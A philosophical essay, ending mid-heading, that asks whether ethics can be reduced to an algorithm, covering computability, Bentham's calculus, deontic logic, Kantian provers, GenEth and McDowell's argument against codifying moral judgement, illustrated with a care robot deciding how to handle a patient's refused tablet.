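# Can ethics be reduced to an algorithm?

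## What it would mean to reduce ethics to an algorithm

The question of whether ethics can be reduced to an algorithm has two parts. The first is whether a step-by-step procedure that a computer could run would capture moral reasoning. The second is whether something that ran the procedure would thereby be a moral agent, a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can properly hold responsible for them. In the 1680s Leibniz hoped for a method of calculation that would settle disputes in ethics as well as physics. Francis Hutcheson and Jeremy Bentham wrote down formulas and procedures in the following century, and since the early 2000s researchers in machine ethics have tried to build systems that make moral decisions themselves. Critics have raised very different objections, some to claims that proponents never made, largely because "reduce" can mean several things.

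### Algorithms, functions and supervenience

An algorithm is a method that someone can carry out mechanically, without judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method: it has finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a human could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil; and doing so requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland, who pictures an "obedient human clerk" who works for as long as necessary. The clerk could do long division this way but could not follow "Don't be cruel", because recognising cruelty already takes moral judgement.

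A function pairs each input with exactly one output, and it is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input. For example, one function returns 1 for a formula of propositional logic if the formula is true no matter which of its sentence letters are true, and 0 otherwise. A clerk can compute it by drawing up a truth table. A formula with n distinct letters needs a table with 2ⁿ rows, so the method is impractical for all but short formulas, but the function is still computable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately gave mathematical definitions of computability, which turned out to cover the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these include every function a clerk could compute by rote. Some functions are not computable, because there are more functions than programs.

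A function can be computable even if nobody knows how to compute it. An example is the function that returns 1 for a number n if the decimal expansion of π contains at least n fives in a row somewhere, and 0 if it doesn't. Either runs of every length occur, and the function always returns 1, or there is a longest run, and the function returns 1 up to that length and 0 beyond it. Each possibility is easy to program, so the function is computable, but nobody knows which program is the right one. Morality might likewise be computable without anyone knowing which algorithm computes it.

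For any of this to apply to ethics, moral verdicts have to depend on the facts of a case in the way that a function's output depends on its input. Philosophers appeal here to supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. If it was wrong of Anna to read her brother's letters but all right for Ben to read his, there must be some other difference between the cases. Perhaps Ben's brother had given permission. Given supervenience, a full non-moral description of a case fixes the moral verdict on it, so there is a function from descriptions to verdicts (one can allow "neither right nor wrong" as an output). But supervenience doesn't guarantee that this function is computable, since it would hold even if the full description of a case were infinitely long or the verdicts followed no pattern that a program could reproduce.

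### Three claims

People who speak of reducing ethics to an algorithm may have any of these in mind:

- the claim about verdicts: some algorithm gives the correct moral verdict for every case that anyone puts to it;
- the claim about rules: one can state morality as a finite set of rules that someone without moral judgement could apply;
- the claim about agents: running the right algorithm is enough to be a moral agent.

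The claims about verdicts and about rules are more similar than they seem, because an algorithm is already a set of instructions that a clerk could follow. Anyone who accepts the claim about verdicts therefore accepts that some set of instructions gets every case right. The claim about rules adds that the instructions *state* morality, so that a person could learn them and find in them what makes it wrong to break a promise. Suppose a neural network with billions of numerical parameters gave perfect verdicts. A patient enough clerk could work through its multiplications by hand, but he might never learn what morality requires by studying the parameters.

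A clerk who issues correct triage decisions by following instructions he doesn't understand is a moral agent, but the instructions didn't make him one. Whether such instructions could make a machine a moral agent is a separate question.

### The lookup table

Imagine that a hospital has numbered 500 hard cases and described each in non-moral terms, and that a judge who never makes mistakes has labeled each one "permissible" or "wrong". A program takes the number of a case, looks up the judge's label and prints it. The program satisfies all four conditions for an algorithm, and it is right about all 500 cases.

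The construction works for any function on finitely many inputs, because a table can list the answers. It works whether the right verdicts depend only on consequences, depend only on duties, or follow no pattern at all. In principle, the table can be any finite size. If twenty yes-or-no features describe a case completely, the table needs 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million. With three hundred features it needs about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe but still finite. Even a table of every case that can be described in a million characters of English would be finite, since there are only finitely many texts of that length.

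So it is easy to show that an algorithm can give the correct verdicts for a finite set of cases, since a table listing them is enough. About the only way to object is to deny that the cases have correct verdicts. Nearly everyone should find the table a disappointing answer to the original question, and anyone who does must be interested in something it lacks.

A list of verdicts on 500 cases gives no answer for case 501. To judge new cases, a program has to capture whatever connects the old ones. Schubert (1974), in *Representative Samples of Programmable Functions*, showed that every computable function has a finite sample of inputs and outputs such that any shortest program reproducing the sample computes the whole function. So if morality is computable, some finite list of verdicts determines all the rest in this way. The result is of limited use because which sample will do depends on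 the machine. Schubert adds that one can in general find the function's other values from such a sample only "in the limit", which means that one's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but one can't tell when they have.

The length of the program also matters. If the shortest program that produced the hospital's verdicts were about as long as the table, the verdicts would have no meaningful codification, and the claim about rules would look false even though the clerk never made a mistake. But a page of principles that produced the same 500 verdicts would be a discovery about ethics.

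Another problem is that the judge made all the moral judgements, and the program only stores and repeats them. Enormous tables make this problem worse because they contain cases that nobody has ever considered, and someone or something has to fill in those rows correctly. Nobody would blame the table for a death in the ward, which raises the question of agency again.

### Leibniz, Hutcheson and Bentham

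The philosophers who first hoped to calculate in ethics wanted a short method for generating answers, not a table listing them. Leibniz, who had built a calculating machine and demonstrated it in London and Paris in 1673, thought that numbers could represent "all sorts of truths", and that people in a dispute could then say "Let us calculate" and see who was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant this to cover metaphysics, physics and ethics as well as mathematics. He never got far with it, and two years before his death he was still writing that he would hope to create such a calculus if he were younger or had talented young men to help him.

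Hutcheson's *Inquiry* of 1725 attempts, in his words, "to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in subjects of Morality". His basic formula is M = B × A, where M is the amount of public good a person produces, B is the person's benevolence and A is their ability, so B = M/A. If a rich woman with an ability of 100 does 10 units of good and a poor woman with an ability of 4 does 2, their benevolence is 0.1 and 0.5, so the poor woman is more virtuous although she has done less good. When self-interest also motivated the person, Hutcheson subtracts its share, I, from the good done, so B = (M − I)/A. The algebra is valid, but it provides no way to measure benevolence or ability. It also grades people, whereas an algorithm for verdicts would have to grade acts.

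Bentham's calculus of pleasures, from 1789, is much nearer to a procedure. Bentham lists seven dimensions in which pleasures and pains vary: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that the opposite kind will not) and extent, which is the number of people affected. One takes a person whom the act affects, adds up the value of each pleasure it would bring, including the later ones, and subtracts the pains. One repeats this for everybody affected and adds the results. In modern notation, leaving nearness in time aside, the value of an act a is roughly

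$$V(a)=\sum_{j}\sum_{k} p_{jk}\, i_{jk}\, d_{jk},$$

where j runs over people and k over the pleasures and pains of each, p is probability, i is intensity (negative for pains) and d is duration. Fecundity and purity come in through the later episodes, and extent through the sum over people.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow a late concert. Two hundred listeners would enjoy it for two hours at an intensity of 3, which makes 1,200. Fifty neighbours each run an even chance of losing three hours' sleep at an intensity of −4, which makes −300. The total is 900, so the town allows the concert. A clerk could do all of this by rote once he had the numbers, but he could not work out the intensities that way, or establish that a −4 for one neighbour equals a −4 for the next. Like the entries in the hospital's table, these have to come from outside the calculation.

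### A standard of right acts, or a way of finding them

Bentham did not expect anyone to go through all this "previously to every moral judgment". His remark points to the distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for finding out which act is right, or at least for choosing one. This distinction matters for every later argument about algorithms in ethics. George Berkeley drew it as early as 1712, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*. He held that the welfare of humanity determines which moral rules we should have, but that when we act we should look only to the rules themselves.

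Philosophers usually use the distinction to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most good. Critics object that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every act for every person for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the reply with golf. The laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Likewise, a good investment is one with a high total return, but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund without trying to forecast returns. On this view, a utilitarian may even have a duty *not* to calculate, if calculating would lead to worse acts.

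In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker holds that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, but he warns of trouble for those who then give rules no part in the criterion of rightness. Under such a theory, a person can follow the prescribed rule faithfully and still act wrongly by the theory's own standard.

The distinction also helps utilitarianism more than it helps the algorithm. Bales's reply defends the theory by giving up the demand for a procedure that always finds the right act, but the claim about verdicts is that such a procedure exists. Like the golfer, a programmer can rely on good rules of thumb, but the resulting machine will be right most of the time, not always. It may well be worth having, and one could use the criterion to compare rival programs and keep the best. This goal is less ambitious than Leibniz's, though,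 and an objection that defeats his may not apply to it.

### The modern case for formalising

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues proposed to do for ethics what David Marr had done for vision. Marr explained seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, and he wanted a mathematically precise account of that process. Awad and colleagues say this approach led to machines that recognise street signs and malignant skin cancers, and that the study of machine vision produced new hypotheses about human vision. They expect moral psychology, moral philosophy and engineering to inform one another in a similar way once people state their theories as algorithms that take a definite input to a definite judgement. They use "algorithm" broadly enough to include statistical models and processes that learn from data. This broad definition matters a great deal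 for the claim about rules but little for the claim about verdicts, since the clerk could, given time, run anything a digital computer runs.

Awad and colleagues' main example is kidney exchange. There are more patients than kidneys, and each kidney suits only some patients. An obvious first algorithm maximises the number of transplants. But several allocations often achieve the same maximum while saving different people, so the program needs another principle to choose between them. Designers can ask the public which features of patients should count, have people choose between pairs of imaginary patients, and fit weights to their choices. Suppose the resulting program favours patients in better general health. Tests on patient data may show that it disadvantages the poor, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure. The designers would then have to revise the principle or the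 weights and test again. Awad and colleagues call this process "computational reflective equilibrium", after the method in moral philosophy of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. It presupposes that cases with the same morally relevant features should get the same answer, a consistency requirement closely related to supervenience.

This answers the problem of the judge better than the lookup table did, because the entries can now be corrected, but the answer is incomplete. A German commission set up in 2016 ruled out any use of victims' ages in the decisions of self-driving cars, while surveys found most people willing to spare the young over the old. Fitting an algorithm to moral judgments cannot settle whether to follow the commission or the public. Awad and colleagues warn that the emphasis on algorithms may lead people to ignore or abandon ethical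 concepts that are hard to formalise, and they leave open how a computational approach should handle conflicts between values with no common measure. They also do not claim that a program which allocates kidneys well would be a moral agent.

### The case against

In *Do androids dream of being good people?*, Génova and colleagues (2023) think that trying to reduce ethics to an algorithm rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and identify three difficulties with it that they think any programmed ethics would share.

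The robot has to recognise who deserves respect, for example by telling whether a shape moving by the roadside is a person or an animal. If animals or intelligent machines also deserve respect, a biological test is not enough, and the program needs what Génova and colleagues call an "ethical dignity test", which has to work even when there are decoys and fakes. This problem did not arise for the hospital's table because someone had already described the cases. The difficulty shows that a program could be wrong about its inputs, but not that people have a method it must lack, since human soldiers also mistake dummies for people.

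The robot also has to foresee consequences. If the rule counted only immediate effects, a killer robot could evade it by arranging for its victim to die a week later, and any other cut-off could be evaded the same way. Older ethical traditions avoid this problem by looking first at what the agent intended. But then the robot must have intentions, and the programmer has to ask what it takes to be a subject at all. The objection has now shifted from whether a machine could get the right answer to whether it could be a subject.

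Finally, the robot has to evaluate the consequences. A child-minding robot must weigh the pleasure of a game against that of a sweet, and both against health and education. Programmers usually combine these factors using weights that Génova and colleagues call rather arbitrary. They also question whether dignity can be measured with electrodes.

One response to this last difficulty is to use machine learning to take the weights from people's judgements. The Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected some 40 million responses to dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one party or another. Génova and colleagues ask whether the sample should include sadists. Anyone who wants to exclude them, or to correct the public's prejudices, is applying a moral standard that did not come from the experiment. This objection seems right, and it is the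 strongest point in their paper. It shows that agreement with the majority cannot be what makes a verdict correct, but not that a program trained on carefully chosen judgements would give incorrect verdicts.

Génova and colleagues also claim that learning changes nothing essential, since the outcome is still "mechanical behavior according to a code of rules", whether programmers wrote the code or a machine learned it. But "code" has two senses here. A trained network does run computer code, which the clerk could follow, but its instructions concern arithmetic, while a code of conduct concerns what to do. Even if ethics is more than following a code of conduct, it remains open whether a network trained on moral judgements follows one. Génova and colleagues concede that robots can perhaps learn to do the right thing, but they deny that this is all there is to ethical life. For them, its core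 is the aspiration to be a good person and to respond to other people as unique. They cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), which describes a range from "operational morality" to "full moral agency", with many grades between. Their concession covers a good part of this range, but not full moral agency.

### Which objection meets which claim

Showing that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules would not rule out a lookup table or neural network that always gives the right verdict. Proofs that certain problems are undecidable are relevant to whether an algorithm could always give the right verdict, but only if the range of cases is unbounded. If the machine has a deadline, arguments about how long computation takes are relevant even when the range is finite.

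People who hold that some values share no scale, or that several moral viewpoints have equal standing, also dispute the claim about verdicts, but at an earlier step, by doubting that there is one correct output for the algorithm to give. The dignity test and the difficulty of forecasting concern the algorithm's inputs. Arguments from embodiment mostly concern the claim about agents, though they also apply to verdicts if noticing what matters in a case requires a body. The argument that a moral agent must be capable of acting wrongly, and that a random generator doesn't provide this capacity, concerns only the claim about agents, because a machine without the capacity might still give the right verdict every time.

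## How moral reasoning has been put into formal systems

Suppose a care robot brings Mrs Novak, who is 80 and lives alone, her morning tablet for high blood pressure, and she refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, ask again in an hour or call the nurse. In Scientific American, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medication. According to CogSci Summaries, their program EthEl also decides when a refusal is serious enough to contact an overseer.

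*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. The methods need very different inputs. Mrs Novak's refusal shows how much moral judgement someone has to exercise before the program starts.

### Calculating expected value

One method is a version of Bentham's calculus in which the programmer can put values on outcomes of any kind, not only pleasures and pains. Suppose that missing a dose gives Mrs Novak a 1 in 100 chance of a stroke, which the programmer values at −500. A missed dose then costs 5 points on average. A second request annoys her, which costs 1 point. A call to the nurse costs 4, because she hates people discussing her behind her back. The expected value of an option a is

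$$EV(a) = -c_a - 5\,m_a,$$

where c is what the robot's act itself costs her and m is the chance that she misses the dose anyway.

| Option | Cost of the act | Chance she misses the dose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 0.8 | −4 |
| Ask again in an hour | 1 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Call the nurse | 4 | 0.1 | −4.5 |

So the robot asks again. If a missed dose of a more important drug subtracted 15 points, the totals would be −12, −8.5 and −5.5, and the robot would call the nurse. If the tablet were a vitamin pill and a missed dose subtracted only half a point, the robot would accept the refusal. A sensible carer would do roughly the same.

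The probabilities could come from medical records, but no record shows that a stroke is 500 times as bad as a second request. If the second request took off 2 points instead of 1, the total for asking again would fall to −4.5 and the robot would accept the refusal. The robot's decision in the original case therefore depends on a number the programmer more or less made up.

The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a fourth, crushing the tablet into Mrs Novak's tea. There is a 5% chance that she notices, which would upset her a great deal (−20) and mean that she misses the dose. The expected value is −1 − 0.25 = −1.25, easily the best of the four. The calculation counts her refusal only as a possible source of unpleasantness, and she suffers none if she never learns that she has swallowed the tablet. A programmer who thinks Mrs Novak has a right to refuse can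 add a penalty for deceiving her, but then the programmer is making the moral judgement, as the judge did for the lookup table.

Real robots have used a related method. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe "consequence engines" built at the Bristol Robotics Lab. The robot simulates its possible actions and the likely movements of people nearby. It scores each action on how close it brings people to danger, the robot to danger and the robot to its goal, then picks the action with the highest weighted sum. This works for stopping someone from walking into a hole. But Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy, which are at issue in Mrs Novak's refusal.

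### Deriving obligations

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can represent a duty to respect the refusal directly. It adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic, so that Op means "it ought to be the case that p". An act is forbidden if it ought not to happen (O¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬p). Besides the usual rules of propositional logic, the standard system has two axioms and a rule:

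- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If q ought to hold whenever p does, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

The usual way to interpret the operator is to imagine a set of ideal worlds where everyone does everything they ought to. Op is true if p is true in all of them.

A robot with an absolute duty to see that Mrs Novak takes her tablet and an absolute duty to respect her refusal has contradictory instructions. Axiom D rules out such conflicts, so someone has to decide in advance which duty gives way. Suppose the hospital decides that the robot must respect refusals. The robot must also keep honest records.

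In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the standard system breaks down over duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty. His example was about a man who ought to help his neighbours, but the drugged tea works just as well. Let r stand for "the robot respects the refusal" and m for "the robot records the dose as missed". The following sentences all seem true of a robot that has put the tablet in the tea:

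1. The robot ought to respect the refusal: Or.
2. It ought to be that if the robot respects the refusal, it records the dose as missed: O(r → m).
3. If the robot does not respect the refusal, it ought not to record the dose as missed: ¬r → O¬m.
4. The robot does not respect the refusal: ¬r.

The contradiction takes four more steps:

5. Or → Om, from line 2 by axiom K.
6. Om, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬m, from lines 3 and 4.
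8. ¬O¬m, from line 6 by axiom D. This contradicts line 7.

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that used it to reason from contradictory moral rules could prove that a robot ought to do anything, including flood a kitchen.

Lines 2 and 3 are both "if" sentences translated into different forms, but giving them the same form doesn't solve the problem. If line 2 becomes r → Om, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true in this logic. The hospital's rule about recording missed doses would then add nothing. If line 3 becomes O(¬r → ¬m), it follows from line 1 alone, and so does its opposite, O(¬r → m). The contradiction disappears, but the only obligation left about the record is Om, so a robot that had just drugged the tea ought to enter a false statement in the file.

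The standard system fails here because it considers only ideal worlds, and in an ideal world nobody has drugged the tea. The usual repair is dyadic deontic logic, which replaces O with a two-place operator, O(q | p), meaning that q is obligatory in the context p. This logic ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in the best worlds where p holds. The hospital might rank a respected refusal with an honest record first, drugged tea with an honest record second, and any false record last. In the best worlds overall, the robot respects the refusal and records the dose as missed. In the best worlds where it drugs the tea, it does not record the dose as missed. Both obligations hold, but in different contexts, so no contradiction follows.

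The program still needs a rule for choosing the context, and a natural one is to include whatever the robot can no longer change. Before the robot makes the tea, it ought to leave the tablet out. If it puts the tablet in anyway, that becomes part of the context, and the robot ought to keep an honest record. This is a success for formalisation, since much of ordinary morality is about what to do after a wrong, such as apologising or paying compensation.

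But the hospital supplied the ranking. A program using this logic can check whether the hospital's rules are consistent and work out what they imply, and it could do the same for a hospital that ranked drugged tea first.

### Kant's test as a program

Kant's universal-law test seems to derive obligations without assuming any. Kant called the principle on which someone acts a maxim, and he held that one should act only on maxims that one could at the same time will as a law for everyone. Borrowing money on a false promise fails the test, because if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises.

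Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) considers three ways a machine might apply the test. In the first, the machine checks whether the universalised maxim is consistent with the facts. This alone would forbid very little, since a world where every carer drugs the tea contains no logical contradiction. In the second, the machine also uses commonsense reasoning, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. For example, it might assume that people drink the tea they ask for, then drop that assumption on learning that the tea often has tablets in it. In the third, moral deliberation resembles revising a set of beliefs, so a new maxim has to cohere with the maxims already held. The summary of a later version of the same title (2011) sets a modest goal, a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that many humans may do no better.

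In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) implements Kant's universal law test in Isabelle, software that searches for proofs and checks them. The program builds on a dyadic deontic logic that others had already implemented there. Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G." Someone wills the maxim if they do A whenever C holds, and the maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when they will it. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh treats a maxim as failing the test if it stops being effective once everyone wills it, and adds an axiom that prohibits every such maxim.

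The maxim "When a patient refuses her tablet, I will hide it in her tea, so that she takes it" is prohibited. If every carer followed it, patients who had refused a tablet would stop drinking the tea, and the trick would no longer work. "When a patient refuses her tablet, I will ask again in an hour, so that she takes it" passes, because some patients would still change their minds even if every carer asked twice. Accepting the refusal also passes. The test therefore rules out hiding the tablet without requiring a number for Mrs Novak's feelings, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should ask again or accept her refusal.

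Singh's examples include lies and jokes. The program needs a definition of each and the assumption that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The goal of a lie requires someone to believe it, so lying fails. A joke can amuse people who don't believe it, so Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

While formalising the test, Singh also discovered that the axiom leads to inconsistency unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes Alan Gewirth's argument, which tries to derive everyone's basic rights from what any agent must claim for themselves. Automated provers helped to reveal hidden problems in that argument too. Finding such problems may be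 the most useful thing provers have done for ethics so far.

Singh's program also passed all eight of the tests she devised for faithfulness to Kantian ethics, one of which was that obligations never contradict one another. The logic without her axiom passed none, and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two. But Singh checked her program against these tests while writing it, so the results show that it does what she intended but are weaker evidence that she chose the right goals for it.

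### How the description decides the result

The robot that drugs the tea could pass the test by describing its act differently. The maxim "When a patient is thirsty, I will serve tea prepared to the doctor's orders, so that she stays well" also describes the act, and it passes easily. A maxim that begins "When the patient is Mrs Novak and it is the first Tuesday in March" passes too, because hardly anyone is ever in those circumstances and people would still trust their tea. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. Singh's example is a man who lies for money "when my name is John Doe". She accepts that her program cannot identify which circumstances are morally relevant.

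A bad description can also make an innocent act fail the test. The maxim "When a patient refuses a tablet, I will call the nurse, so that she comes and talks to the patient" fails because the nurses would have no time to come if every carer called at every refusal, yet there is nothing wrong with the call. Adding "that she badly needs" after "tablet" would probably save the maxim. Singh discusses a similar mistake. Critics object that "When I am a man, I will marry a man" fails because universal compliance would end sexual reproduction. Kantians reply that people marry because they love someone, so the maxim should begin "When I love a man", and then it passes. The reply is convincing, but it relies on knowledge of what marriage is for, which the program lacks.

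Even in Singh's most impressive example, the difficult part was choosing how to describe the act, and Korsgaard had already done that. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so lying to him seems to fail the test. Korsgaard replied that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the real maxim is one of lying to a liar. In Isabelle, Singh proves that this is permissible. She notes, however, that the proof doesn't use the commonsense assumptions she had supplied, because they are too weak to support a prohibition on lying to a liar.

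Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) tries to prevent tailoring by leaving out circumstances, so that a maxim consists only of an act and a purpose. The agent wills a world in which everyone with that purpose does that kind of act, wills to act on the maxim there too, and looks for a contradiction. This is awkward in Mrs Novak's case, because "I will offer her the tablet so that she takes it" is the same maxim before and after she refuses, unless someone has already decided that the refusal matters and defined "offering a tablet after a refusal" as a separate act.

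Olson says that his logic needs only non-moral background knowledge. The facts he supplies are non-moral, but some of them are false. To condemn false promises, he assumes that people believe a promise to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. Since some people do make false promises, honest promises wouldn't work either, and the test would condemn them too. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, and he plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". He also concedes that describing the act may still take moral judgement. His example is a murderer who says, truthfully, that he is destroying a collection of cells.

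### Principles learned from ethicists

One can start with verdicts and look for the rule behind them, instead of starting with a theory. In 2006 Anderson, Anderson and Armen tried this on a type of medical dilemma involving three duties in 18 possible combinations. Their program needed ethicists' verdicts on only four cases to find a principle that covered the rest.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a more general system of the same name, which scores each option on every duty at stake, with positive numbers for satisfying the duty and negative numbers for violating it. Suppose the duties to Mrs Novak are to protect her health and to respect her autonomy. Accepting her refusal of the blood-pressure tablet scores −1 for health and +1 for autonomy, and calling the nurse scores +1 and −1. The ethicists say the robot should accept. GenEth subtracts the worse option's scores from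 the better one's, which gives (−2, +2). In another case, she refuses a heart drug that she urgently needs. Accepting her refusal scores (−2, +1), and calling the nurse scores (+2, −1). The ethicists say the robot should call the nurse, so the difference is (+4, −2).

The learning procedure begins with a rule that is true of every pair of options, which amounts to treating them all as equally good. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the rule no longer favours any option that the ethicists rejected. If this excludes a verdict that the ethicists gave, the procedure adds another clause to cover it. From the two cases above, one gets a rule like this: option a is preferable to option b if

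$$\Delta H \ge 3 \quad\text{or}\quad (\Delta H \ge -3 \text{ and } \Delta A \ge -1),$$

where ΔH and ΔA are a's scores for health and autonomy minus b's. If one plots the two differences on a plane, the rule divides it into regions, and the region where a case falls determines the verdict. The robot can also explain itself by citing the clause it used and the case behind that clause. A neural network trained on the same verdicts would not provide this.

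The clauses can still conflict in new cases. Suppose Mrs Novak refuses an antibiotic, and accepting her refusal scores (−1, +1) while calling the nurse scores (+2, −1). Calling is preferable under the first clause because it is better by 3 for health. But accepting is preferable under the second because it is worse by only 3 for health and is better for autonomy. GenEth would have to count this as a tie. Anderson and Anderson's published principle for a car that can take over from its driver has the same weakness. An option is preferable under one clause if it is at least a point better at staying in lane, and under another if it is at least a point better at preventing a collision. If the car has to leave its lane to miss a bale of hay, staying and swerving are each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle drawn from six cases can't cover everything, and that further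 cases would probably refine it.

GenEth also applies supervenience. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists give different verdicts, the system reports a contradiction, and the ethicists have to find a morally relevant difference that the scores leave out. If they would respect Mrs Novak's refusal on an ordinary day but not when she is delirious with fever, they have to add a feature, such as her ability to decide for herself, or use a finer scale. The list of duties can therefore grow as new cases come in.

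To test the principles GenEth had learned, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered reminders to take medication, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, which the principles already fitted. One of the five was also the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%.

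The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment, a question close to Mrs Novak's case. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. If the robot does nothing while ethicists disagree, it in effect accepts Mrs Novak's refusal.

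### From the kitchen to the input

In all four approaches, someone has already chosen a theory, or at least a list of duties, and none of the resulting programs can show that it is the right one to use. The choice changes the result, since the expected-value calculation favours the drugged tea, while the hospital's ranking and Singh's version of Kant's test forbid it.

Someone also has to describe the case, which is harder than it looks. Mrs Novak's "no" might mean that the tablets make her dizzy, that she has already taken one, or that she would like to finish her breakfast first. Dennis and Fisher observe that the case studies for most such systems either use very simple methods to interpret the evidence or supply it ready-made. Their survey includes the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons, which vetoes any lethal action that breaks a prohibition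 or leaves an obligation unmet. Its case studies assume that the weapon can identify its targets accurately, and they provide the necessary information at the start.

Singh proposes adding a parser that would turn real situations into maxims for the prover, perhaps with the help of machine learning. *Taking Principles Seriously* likewise sets out a hybrid, in which machine learning works alongside ethical principles stated in modal logic. A language model could plausibly do the parsing when someone describes the case in words. The prover would then guard against errors of logic, but not against a poor description. If the language model wrote "I will make her some tea" and left out the tablet in the cup, the proof would be valid, but for a maxim that misdescribed the act.

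Once someone has supplied the theory and the description, the programs reach their verdicts mechanically. The principles that GenEth learns are also short enough for a person to read and dispute, so in narrow domains they support at least part of the claim about rules. The clerk could apply the rule about health and autonomy to any two lists of scores without knowing what the scores were about. But to fill in the scores himself, he would have to decide, without instructions, how far a second request intrudes on a woman who has already said no.

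## Whether moral judgement can be written down as rules

One could give the clerk more rules for filling in GenEth's scores for Mrs Novak, for example that a second request scores −1 and a third −2. He would then need to know whether "Are you sure?" counts as a request, and whether it still does if she has just asked him which tablet this is. John McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules, however subtle and thoughtful its author, can capture what a good person knows about how to act. If he is right, moral judgement cannot be written down as rules.

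### McDowell's argument

McDowell's example of a virtue is kindness. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, acts for that reason and reliably gets it right. Sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, even though respecting that right will upset somebody else, so a kind person must also be able to tell when fairness matters more. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others, and that virtue in general is a single ability to recognise what situations require.

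It is natural to ask what such a person knows, and to expect a list of principles in reply. Together with the facts of a case, the principles would entail what to do. McDowell's argument against this picture goes roughly as follows:

1. If a good person's judgements came from a code, one could write down universal principles from which, given the facts, each right judgement followed.
2. The best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, as Aristotle said.
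3. So whatever code one draws up, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically seems wrong, even to an author who hasn't changed her mind about anything.
4. A good person's judgements therefore do not come from a code.

McDowell says in a footnote that any universal formula that seems to fit our moral judgements will contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. Suppose Clara tries to write down what she believes about honesty between friends, starting with "Tell a friend the truth when she asks for it". Then a friend who is about to go on stage asks whether last night's performance was as bad as it felt. Clara would say something encouraging, so she adds "unless the truth would hurt her and do no good". Another friend asks whether her late husband was unfaithful. The truth would hurt, and it is hard to say what good it would do, but Clara thinks it would be wrong to lie, so she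 adds "except where the friend has a right to know". The rule now matches her judgement in both cases, but only someone who can already tell when a friend has a right to know can apply it.

Step 3 needs more support than McDowell gives it. He says that the awkward cases would "inevitably" turn up, and that codification should seem implausible to anyone without prejudice, but he doesn't prove it. Clara's failures don't prove it either, since her fortieth attempt might succeed. A utilitarian could also accept that every code will clash with Clara's convictions and say that her convictions are mistaken. McDowell is asking whether a person's moral outlook can be codified, but the claim about rules concerns morality itself, and a simple principle could be true even if it sometimes struck nearly everybody as wrong. McDowell suspects that utilitarianism attracts people partly because they can't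 bear to be without a decision procedure. Even if he is right about their motives, the theory could still be true. His argument is strongest against people who want a code to agree with careful judgements about cases, as the designers of GenEth do.

### Adding 2

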